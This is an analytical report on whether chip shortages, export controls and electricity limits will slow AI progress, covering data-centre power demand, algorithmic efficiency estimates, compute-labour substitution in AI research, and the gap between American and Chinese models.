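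Software is another obstacle, as DeepSeek found when it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, it couldn't complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia. Training is harder than running a finished model because tens of thousands of chips have to exchange data throughout the run. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. In December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

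### The effect of export controls

The United States first restricted China's access to chipmaking equipment, then extended the controls to advanced AI chips generally in October 2022. It tightened them in 2023, added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024 and Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then loosened some rules later that year. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026.

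Restrictions on equipment matter as much as restrictions on finished chips. Without EUV machines, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to persist until 2030.

China has nevertheless obtained many restricted chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing. Even including smuggled chips and those it makes itself, China has acquired only about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022, compared with 72 per cent for the United States.

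That gap doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because American companies would probably have bought more chips anyway. A proposal to relax the controls gives a better idea of their effect. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. While supply is short, those exports would leave fewer chips for other buyers. In March 2026, when uncertainty over the rules stalled H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved the TSMC manufacturing capacity for those chips to its Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered.

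Opponents of the controls argue that selling China some chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology and slow its own industry. CNAS replies that Beijing is already spending billions on domestic chips and would continue either way. The opponents have a stronger argument about software. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading laboratories used it heavily and exposed its faults. The controls may give Huawei the same kind of help by forcing Chinese laboratories to use its chips. But better software can't supply the memory China lacks, so the controls will probably keep China short of computing power for the rest of the decade, although its best models are only months behind the American leaders.

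## Electricity as a limit

Many American developers fear they will have enough advanced chips but too little electricity, while China has plenty of electricity but few advanced chips. According to an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua (张, ed., November 2026), electricity has replaced chips as the bottleneck in the United States. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports a similar warning from Goldman Sachs.

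### Four meanings of "the energy limit"

An electricity limit can mean that a country generates too little electricity, that a site has no adequate grid connection, that manufacturers have sold out of equipment, or that local people object. For example, a developer that wants to build a one-gigawatt data centre outside a Texas town could wait years for a power line strong enough to supply it, even though the state may have electricity to spare on all but the hottest afternoons. If the developer builds its own power station instead, it has to wait for gas turbines, and the county can still refuse a permit.

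Generating enough electricity is the least pressing of these problems worldwide. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely cited figures. Its April report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use 950 in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. (A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year.) The agency's autumn outlook gives roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

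The American share is much larger. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects data centres to use up to 11.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2030, compared with about 4.4 per cent in 2023. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the IEA forecasts that total American electricity consumption will rise by almost 2 per cent a year, more than twice the rate of the past decade. Even so, Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States has enough electricity but that the difficulty is getting it to the right places.

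Long waits for grid connections support Gillett's argument. Spencer and Singh report that a connection can take five to ten years in many places. In Texas, large customers had applied for 63 gigawatts of connections by December 2024, about three-quarters of it for data centres. By January 2026 the queue had passed 230 gigawatts, although the state's record demand is 85 gigawatts. Most of these projects may never be built, since a developer who needs one site can apply for several. But the grid operator has to study the applications, so speculative ones can delay projects that developers do intend to build.

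Equipment takes years to arrive, though less time than the slowest grid connections. Transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, take two to three years, and gas turbines take about five. Turbine orders rose 70 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

### How fast demand for power grows

If developers double their computing while their chips do twice as much work per unit of energy, they need no extra power. In general,

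growth in power = growth in computing / growth in chip efficiency.

The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Spencer and Singh put the improvement in leading chips at 30 to 40 per cent a year. With the middle of that range, power demand grows by a factor of

2.5 / 1.35 ≈ 1.85,

so it doubles in a little over 13 months. Better cooling can reduce the total, but a site that has already cut its cooling to a minimum can't save much more that way.

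Published forecasts are much lower than this rate would imply:

| Basis | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Recent chip sales and efficiency | 1.85-fold | 22-fold |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, AI in the United States, 2025 to 2030 | 1.6-fold | 10-fold |
| IEA, AI-focused data centres worldwide, 2025 to 2030 | 1.25-fold | just over 3-fold |

The middle row comes from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. It projects that American AI will need more than 50 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 5. S&P Global reports that this would be over 5 per cent of the country's generating capacity. That looks manageable nationally, but individual sites are harder to supply. Training one leading model could take more than 4 gigawatts by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*.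 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest now under construction, should draw 1.2 gigawatts. Developers can split a training run among several sites, as Epoch AI also assumed in its 2024 estimate of feasible training runs.

The IEA's forecast is low because it assumes that yearly shipments of AI chips will only slightly more than double between 2025 and 2030. Spencer and Singh took this assumption from the computer industry's own projections, and they also allow for shortages of memory, turbines and grid connections. Their figure of 950 terawatt-hours therefore estimates how much electricity data centres will actually use, which may be well below what developers would use if they could get the power. Because the forecast already includes these shortages, it can't show that supply will be adequate.

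The IEA also counts 93 large AI sites with a total planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*; Udinmwen, 2026, *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*). Running at full power all year, these sites would use about 438 terawatt-hours, almost as much as the whole increase that Spencer and Singh expect from all the world's data centres by 2030. Either the forecast is too low, or many of the sites will open late or run well below capacity.

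Demand also depends on what people use AI for. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours. Spencer and Singh estimate that an agent reasoning through a moderately complex task uses about 50 watt-hours in its chips alone, roughly 200 times as much. One gigawatt-hour would cover about four billion of these text requests or 20 million of these tasks. The energy needed for a given task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year, but total consumption has kept rising because people give the models longer tasks.

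### The argument that chips will outrun power

Chip factories can increase their output faster than grid companies can build power lines. If that continues, developers will eventually own chips they have nowhere to run. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who think this is already happening: "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them".

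Leaving chips idle for lack of power is expensive. Spencer and Singh estimate that an advanced AI data centre, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or about $45 billion for a one-gigawatt site. If that investment loses its value evenly over five years, a finished site without power loses $2.25 billion in value every quarter. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, puts the loss at about $10 billion in revenue for each quarter's delay. Huang benefits if customers hurry to buy his chips, and revenue isn't profit, but either estimate would make delay expensive enough to explain why developers try so hard to get power sooner.

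Bryant's main evidence is Morgan Stanley's estimate that American data centres will be about a third short of the electricity they need through 2028. According to the Xinhua article, Morgan Stanley expects demand of 97 gigawatts by 2028 and a gap of 70 gigawatts before on-site gas generators, fuel cells and nuclear projects are included. Those sources would supply 37 gigawatts, reducing the gap to 33 gigawatts, or 34 per cent of demand. Spencer and Singh expect on-site gas to power only 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2030. If on-site supply in the United States reached only that range by 2028, the gap would be 43 to 55 gigawatts.

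The estimate of demand may be too high. Bryant explains that Morgan Stanley bases it on the power needed by the chips it expects companies to sell. But Spencer and Singh cite analysts who think the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits production to about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. Over three years, that would be 75 gigawatts worldwide, or about 90 with cooling and other overheads. The United States has acquired about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022, and the same share of 90 gigawatts is 65. By Morgan Stanley's figures, 64 gigawatts would have power (demand of 97 minus a shortfall of 33). On these assumptions, the United States would have almost enough electricity for the servers that the memory supply allows, and few chips would stand idle.

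This rough calculation assumes that Morgan Stanley's 97 gigawatts covers chips sold from 2026 to 2028, and it leaves out ordinary servers, which also need power. If memory makers expanded quickly in 2028, the gap would return. Still, the calculation shows that predicting idle chips requires a high forecast of chip production as well as a low forecast of power supply.

Bryant's other evidence is a count by the research firm Currence, which found that half of the large data centre projects announced for 2026 had yet to break ground. A lack of power is only one possible reason. Bryant also mentions labour shortages, late permits and cautious lenders, and cites a BloombergNEF estimate that first-time developers are behind almost half of the planned American capacity. Projects that haven't started also don't have chips waiting for power. The website Data Center Map lists American projects under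 construction with a combined demand of 69.6 gigawatts, more than the 49.2 gigawatts of the data centres now running.

High rents for chips also don't show whether chips or power are scarcer. A customer who rents an H100 for an hour pays for a chip that is already installed and connected, so the rent would rise if there were too few chips or too few places to run them. Many chips sitting in warehouses, or falling prices for new chips while rents stayed high, would be much better evidence that power was the tighter limit.

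Buyers will also try to avoid owning idle chips. Amazon says it typically buys servers a few months before a data centre opens, so a delayed grid connection should delay the order too. Developers can also replace old chips at sites that already have power. If efficiency improves by 35 per cent a year, replacing four-year-old chips with new ones gives about 3.3 times as much computing from the same power supply (1.35⁴). This is expensive, since the old chips may still be useful, but it needs no new power line.

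### Paying more for electricity

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so developers can afford to pay far more for it than most other electricity users can. One kilowatt used all year is 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which costs $876 at 10 cents each. The capital cost of $45,000 per kilowatt, spread over five years, is $9,000 a year, so electricity is about 9 per cent of the total. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total by about 9 per cent. If developers passed the full increase on to customers, the accounting office's two-dollar draft tax return would cost about $2.18.

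Developers have even more reason to pay for speed. One gigawatt of electricity for three months costs about $220 million at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Even if Huang's $10 billion figure were ten times too high, the lost revenue would still be more than four times the electricity bill.

In the short run, however, the supply of turbines is limited, so a high bid mostly moves equipment from one customer to another. It can also bring unusual equipment into use. Some companies are converting engines from retired aircraft into generators, and xAI has installed eight of them in Mississippi. Audun Martinsen, an analyst at the energy research firm Rystad Energy, says that getting power quickly matters more than cost or efficiency, and that converted engines can get a data centre running in two years.

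### Power stations at the site

Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026), counts 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects for American data centres. Satellite images show that land clearing or construction has started at only about a fifth of them.

Powering a data centre with on-site gas also takes more turbines than supplying the same demand from the grid. An isolated site has to keep spare generators because it has no other power stations to make up the difference when one fails. Its load can also swing by more than half of the site's capacity within a second, because thousands of chips start and stop work together. Spencer and Singh calculate that an on-site gas plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre uses. A one-gigawatt site would therefore need 1.3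 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators, and new turbines take about five years to arrive.

Solar panels and batteries avoid the turbine shortage. In a sunny place, panels produce about 20 per cent of their maximum output on average, so supplying one kilowatt around the clock takes five kilowatts of panels, plus about 18 kilowatt-hours of batteries for the night. If panels cost $1 a watt to install and batteries $200 a kilowatt-hour, the total is $8,600, about a fifth of the $45,000 per kilowatt that the data centre costs. But at two hectares per megawatt, the panels for a one-gigawatt site would cover 100 square kilometres, and a run of cloudy days would still require gas generators or a grid connection.

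### Using less at peak hours

Grid companies build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a customer who can cut back in those hours is much easier to connect. The IEA recommends offering faster connections to data centres that agree to do this. A site that halved its use during the 100 most strained hours of the year would give up less than 0.6 per cent of its yearly energy, far less than it would lose by opening a year later.

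Training suits this arrangement because a developer can pause a run and resume it later. But customers expect immediate answers, so the company would have to move the work of answering them to another region or run it on batteries. Running half of a one-gigawatt site on batteries for four hours takes two gigawatt-hours of storage. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, partly to smooth the rapid swings in their demand. Flexible use does little for a site with no power line or a region that is short of electricity all year.

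### Building abroad or in orbit

Other countries have some of the same problems. Britain has 140 proposed data centres that could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers have proposed almost 10 gigawatts of data centres in the Middle East, but most of the largest projects there are at an early stage, and combatants have attacked data centres in conflict zones.

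China is the clearest exception. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that Chinese electricity consumption will grow 5.5 per cent in 2026. China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, so the increase would be about 550 terawatt-hours, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. But export controls keep most advanced American chips out of China.

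SpaceX wants to put processors into orbit, where the sun can shine on solar panels almost all the time. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre. Panels that convert a quarter of it would need an area of about 3 square kilometres to supply one gigawatt. The chips would turn nearly all of that power into heat, and with no air or water to carry it away, the station would have to radiate it into space. A flat radiator with two sides at temperature T sheds at most

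2 × σ × T⁴

watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^−8. At 300 kelvins, or 27°C, that is about 920 watts, so the radiators would cover at least another 1.1 square kilometres.

Launch costs matter more than area. Five years of electricity on the ground costs $4,380 per kilowatt at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the whole station weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt, orbit could save money only if launches cost less than about $440 a kilogram, even with free solar panels. A one-gigawatt station would weigh 10,000 tonnes and need 100 launches of 100 tonnes each. Technicians also couldn't easily replace a failed chip. Free sunlight is therefore a weak reason to build in orbit. Avoiding years of waiting for power on Earth is a better one, but only if SpaceX can build and launch the stations sooner than other companies can get that power.

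### Local consent

Most large AI data centres are close to where people live. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Spencer and Singh cite a count of 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, that were stopped or delayed amid local opposition in the second quarter of 2025. Some communities have since imposed moratoria, which temporarily halt construction.

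Many objections to data centres concern electricity bills, but whether a data centre raises bills depends on the local grid. Suppose a town's grid costs $100 million a year to run and delivers one billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 500 million kilowatt-hours and the grid has spare capacity, the grid cost falls to 6.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the data centre needs new lines costing $80 million a year and all customers share that cost, it rises to 12 cents. Regulators can protect residents by charging the data centre for the new lines, which developers can usually afford.

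Money does less to overcome objections to noise, pollution or the loss of land, and generating power on site can make these problems worse. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a permit for a gas pipeline that would have let a large data centre Oracle plans to use bypass the grid. Oracle responded in September 2026 with a force majeure notice, which could excuse it from some obligations because of events outside its control, and it will defer payments if the site isn't ready in 2028.

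### When and where power binds

Electricity is already the main limit at many individual sites in the United States and Europe. Across the United States, it is most likely to become a tighter limit than chips between about 2028 and the early 2030s. By 2028 TSMC's new factories should be in production and the memory shortage may have begun to ease, but a gas turbine ordered at the end of 2026 would not arrive until around 2031, and a new grid connection could take longer. If memory stays scarce until 2030, as the head of SK Hynix thinks it might, chips could remain the tighter limit for most of that period.

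Goldman's phrase "forever bottleneck" overstates the evidence. Spencer and Singh expect the physical constraints to start easing after 2030, as manufacturers expand and new lines open. The best argument for a longer shortage is that demand may keep growing too. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, notes that if American AI's power demand grew from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030 and kept growing at that rate, it would reach 500 by 2035, more electricity than all American customers now buy. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, concludes that companies need to invest much more in energy now.

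Growth on that scale probably won't happen, but a shortage of electricity would be more likely to slow the growth of computing than to stop it. If American AI stayed at 50 gigawatts after 2030, developers could still replace old chips with more efficient ones. If efficiency improved by 35 per cent a year, computing would take 7.7 years to grow tenfold, compared with 2.5 years at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. Each tenfold increase would therefore take about five years longer, until chips approached the physical limits on their efficiency. The shortage would affect prices mainly through competition for sites that already have power.

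## Whether AI progress depends on more computing

If a shortage of power stretched a tenfold increase in computing from 2.5 years to 7.7, better AI would arrive later only if it needed that computing. The argument that shortages will slow AI has two premises, and people who make it often leave the second unstated:

1. Shortages of chips or power will slow the growth of computing.
2. AI can't keep improving at its present pace unless computing keeps growing at its present pace.

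Developers use computing to train models, to run experiments to find better training methods, and to run finished models for customers and, increasingly, as research assistants. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a shortage of computing for each of these research uses as a separate possible bottleneck, alongside shortages of human researchers and data.

A single training run can be a small part of a company's total spending. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that costs about $210 million. Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026, nearly $10 billion by You's estimate, would pay for more than 40 such runs. A shortage of computing would therefore affect experiments and customers long before it prevented a run of that size.

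### How researchers measure better methods

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* infers from such comparisons that the computing needed to reach a given score fell two- to fivefold a year. Researchers count this fall as algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better training data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain.

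A company can measure the efficiency gain directly. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented figures in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. From the performance of its older models, it calculates that matching the new model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations. The efficiency gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

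Outsiders rarely have those figures, so they work from public test scores. Few models from different years have taken the same tests, because a test that was hard in 2021 is too easy now. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

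where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when C equals D. Two models that share no tests can still be compared if each shares some with a third. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

That figure is very uncertain. According to Epoch AI, published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Companies disclose the training compute of only a few models, and some estimates assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the rate up to nine times slower than one well-known estimate. Most studies also miss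 much of the improvement in reinforcement learning.

How much AI progress is credited to better methods rather than more computing depends partly on how engineering work is counted. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard to keep ever faster chips busy. If they succeed, the chips run at the same percentage of full speed as before, so an outside observer records more computing and no improvement in methods.

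A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, equivalent to doubling in under five months, would be unusually fast. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that better algorithms in other areas of computer science often have the same effect as doubling the available computing every one to two years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) summarises Katja Grace's review of chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields, which found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as better hardware.

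If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase takes two years. If training compute stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, the thousandfold increase would take 3.9 years, roughly half the pace. This assumes that researchers can keep finding better methods without more computing, and that the methods work as well at a fixed scale.

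### Kaplan's account of Claude

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable available at release. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025, so Anthropic overtook it with less than a fifth of the computing.

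Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figure applies only to "most" models, so the largest, such as Claude Fable, may have used more. Outsiders can't check the figure, but Anthropic has no obvious regulatory motive to understate it. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the company has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10^26 operations to 10^25, which would cover more of its own models.

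Reinforcement learning produced some of the gains, as it did between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

Reinforcement learning uses computing too, so these comparisons don't show that the gains came without extra computing. A better example is GPT-5, which probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5 but beats it on many tests, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. The timing of recent progress also fits Kaplan's account. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up came at about the time laboratories turned to reasoning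 models and reinforcement learning.

Kaplan nevertheless calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because a company may need a great deal of computing to work out how to train a model but relatively little to then train it. That would help explain why Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year while most of its models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Serving customers also accounts for some of the growth.

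### Methods that pay off at large scale

Some improvements do little for small models and a lot for large ones. The best-documented case is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI describes experiments in which a modern transformer trained with 10^15 operations was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM. With thirty times as much computing (3 × 10^16 operations), it was 26 times as efficient.

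If the advantage kept growing in this way, it would exceed 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations. Most of that gain would come from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Algorithmic progress that looks like a steady stream of inventions might then come mostly from growth in computing, which makes a few old inventions more valuable. If computing stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too.

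The experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, so the estimate for 10^23 extends the trend 100,000-fold beyond the data. Epoch AI also doubts that scale can explain why models improved over the past year, when training compute did not grow much. It thinks better data is a more likely cause.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this at small scale. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44-fold, or only 1.9-fold a year.

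Patel and Han's rate of 1.9-fold is far below Ho and colleagues' sixfold, as one would expect if many improvements need scale. But Patel and Han used only public recipes and data, fairly easy tests and no reinforcement learning, each of which could also lower the figure. Their result also suggests that developers can replace some training compute by spending money on data. Developers spend billions of dollars on data, and well-chosen text lets a model learn more from the same number of operations.

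Davidson accepts that scale inflates the usual measurements but thinks the effect is small. In his example, the company could train a model with its 2026 methods and only the 10^25 operations it used in 2025. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold. The difference is modest because computing only tripled between the two models, whereas it grew by many orders of magnitude after the invention of the transformer. Davidson suspects that companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep the distortion small. He has asked them to publish the data, since his own figures are made up.

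### Experiments and DeepMind's record

The scale of experiments also affects whether researchers recognise better methods. Davidson gives another invented example, about a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. In the example, this design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might see the 10 per cent gain and drop the idea as not worth the extra complexity.

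In explaining its own progress, Google DeepMind gives computing more credit than Kaplan does. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, found no significant overall acceleration in the company's AI research, even though AI had automated parts of it. The company's internal index of capabilities had been rising steadily. Argon, its strongest model at the time, scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing and more organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Because both increased together, one model's score can't show how much each contributed.

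In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more of the credit, telling the *Financial Times* that its help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly they came out (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The company released four of them in five weeks. The two statements can both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may be doing a growing share of the work while the overall pace stays the same. Faster releases also don't necessarily mean that capability is growing faster.

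### Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce computing

McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Whether that can happen depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. Economists describe this with the formula

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r),

where Y is research output, K is the computing available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight of computing. The exponent r, which is always below 1, measures how easily one input replaces the other.

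Suppose a = 0.5, r = −1 and K = 1. The formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/L) = 2 / (1 + 1/L).

With one unit of labour, output is 1. As labour increases without limit, 1/L shrinks to zero and output approaches 2, so unlimited AI researchers can at most double it. They would have excellent ideas but would have to wait for chips to test them. If r is above zero, output has no such limit:

| Research labour (L) | Output if r = −1 | Output if r = 0.5 |
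|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

When r is negative, the limit is K × a^(1/r), which is very sensitive to r. With the same a and K, the limit is 1.19 if r is −4 and 1,024 if r is −0.1. So even if research needs both inputs, scarce computing might not hold it back much.

Even a limit of 2 could matter a great deal. If Y is the number of times efficiency doubles in a year, a sixfold yearly gain is about 2.6 doublings. Twice that is about 5.2 doublings, or a 36-fold gain. The gain could be smaller, though, because good ideas may get harder to find and researchers working in parallel may duplicate one another's work.

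Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − r), instead of r. It measures how much a company changes its mix of inputs when their relative prices change. If computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the ratio of computing to researchers rises by about σ per cent. A value above 1 means either input can largely replace the other, and a value near 0 means a company needs them in fixed proportions.

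*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives two estimates of σ for AI research. The baseline model suggests that computing and labour are strong substitutes. The alternative model puts σ close to 0, in which case extra researchers would add almost nothing without extra chips.

The estimates disagree because they treat experiments differently. Suppose a laboratory's research computing and its largest training runs both grow 16-fold. Measured in operations, the laboratory has far more computing per researcher than before. But if an experiment is useful only when it is nearly as large as the latest models, the laboratory can run no more useful experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu account for this growth in the size of experiments in their alternative model. They had limited data on wages and research computing, and they hope randomised experiments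 will give a better answer.

The right value probably lies between the two, because laboratories can learn some things from small experiments but not everything. AI researchers might also get more out of the same amount of computing by designing smaller tests and stopping bad runs early. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that this could overcome the shortage, but nobody has good evidence on how much it would help.

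People could also remain a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do. Better methods can get more AI labour out of each chip or let AI take over tasks from people. If AI becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, the tasks left to people slow the research. The model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so any such shortages would be a separate limit.

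Models of self-improving AI combine such effects in a single ratio:

returns to research = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

In the standard models, a ratio above 1 means that AI systems working on better AI would produce ever faster progress on a fixed stock of chips, and a ratio below 1 means that progress would slow to a stop. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, so a modest correction could change the forecast. Replacing Davidson's 3.3-fold gain with 2.5-fold lowers the growth rate by about a quarter (ln 2.5 / ln 3.3 ≈ 0.76), which would turn a ratio of 1.2 into 0.9. Epoch AI notes that some of these estimates are too low because they are based on methods improving only threefold a year.

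### How far behind developers with fewer chips are

Export controls leave Chinese developers short of advanced chips, so their progress is a natural test of whether AI depends on more computing. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October Epoch AI had estimated that such open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed.

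A short lag seems to show that computing hardly matters, but it doesn't. Since 2022 the United States has acquired about seven times as much AI computing as China. Suppose the leading developers' training budgets differ by the same factor and their methods are equally good. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, the Chinese developers would be

ln 7 / ln 30 ≈ 0.57 years

behind, or about seven months. When the whole field moves this fast, even a large shortage of computing produces a lag of only months.

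Followers can also copy the leaders by reading published research and by training their models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, using 3 per cent of the computing needed to train BERT. Copying can bring a developer close to the leaders with little computing, but it doesn't show that the developer could have got there first. The real lag may also be longer than three months, because the leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released.

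Algorithmic progress at the frontier can look faster than it is when estimates include how quickly developers catch up with inefficient models. In a discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one commenter objected that Grok 3 and Llama had used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily match them with much less. The commenter suggested reporting the pace of catching up with such models separately from the pace of catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

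Plenty of computing power isn't enough by itself to match the leading models. Amazon designs its own AI chips and runs some of the largest data centres, but Raschka put Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, about six months behind the leaders, twice as far behind as Kimi.

### How the premise changes forecasts

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models had been rising by 0.55 units a year on their scale. They also matched the scale to the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time people need for them. If the trend continued, models would complete tasks that take people about 17 weeks by October 2028, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They acknowledge that this simple forecast does not account for what drives the trend.

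Suppose capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and a shortage halves the growth of training compute on that scale, from fivefold a year to 2.2-fold. The date for 17-week tasks then depends on what happens to methods:

| Effect on methods | Growth in training compute | Improvement in methods | Date for 17-week tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 5-fold a year | 6-fold a year | October 2028 |
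| Methods improve as before | 2.2-fold | 6-fold | autumn 2029 |
| Methods slow down with computing | 2.2-fold | 2.4-fold | autumn 2031 |
| AI researchers double research output | 2.2-fold | 36-fold | early 2028 |

The same shortage delays the milestone by one year if progress in methods does not depend on computing, and by three years if it depends on computing completely. If AI researchers can double output despite the shortage, the milestone arrives earlier than it would have without one. Forecasters who agree about chips and power can therefore disagree by more than three years about a milestone that is two years away.

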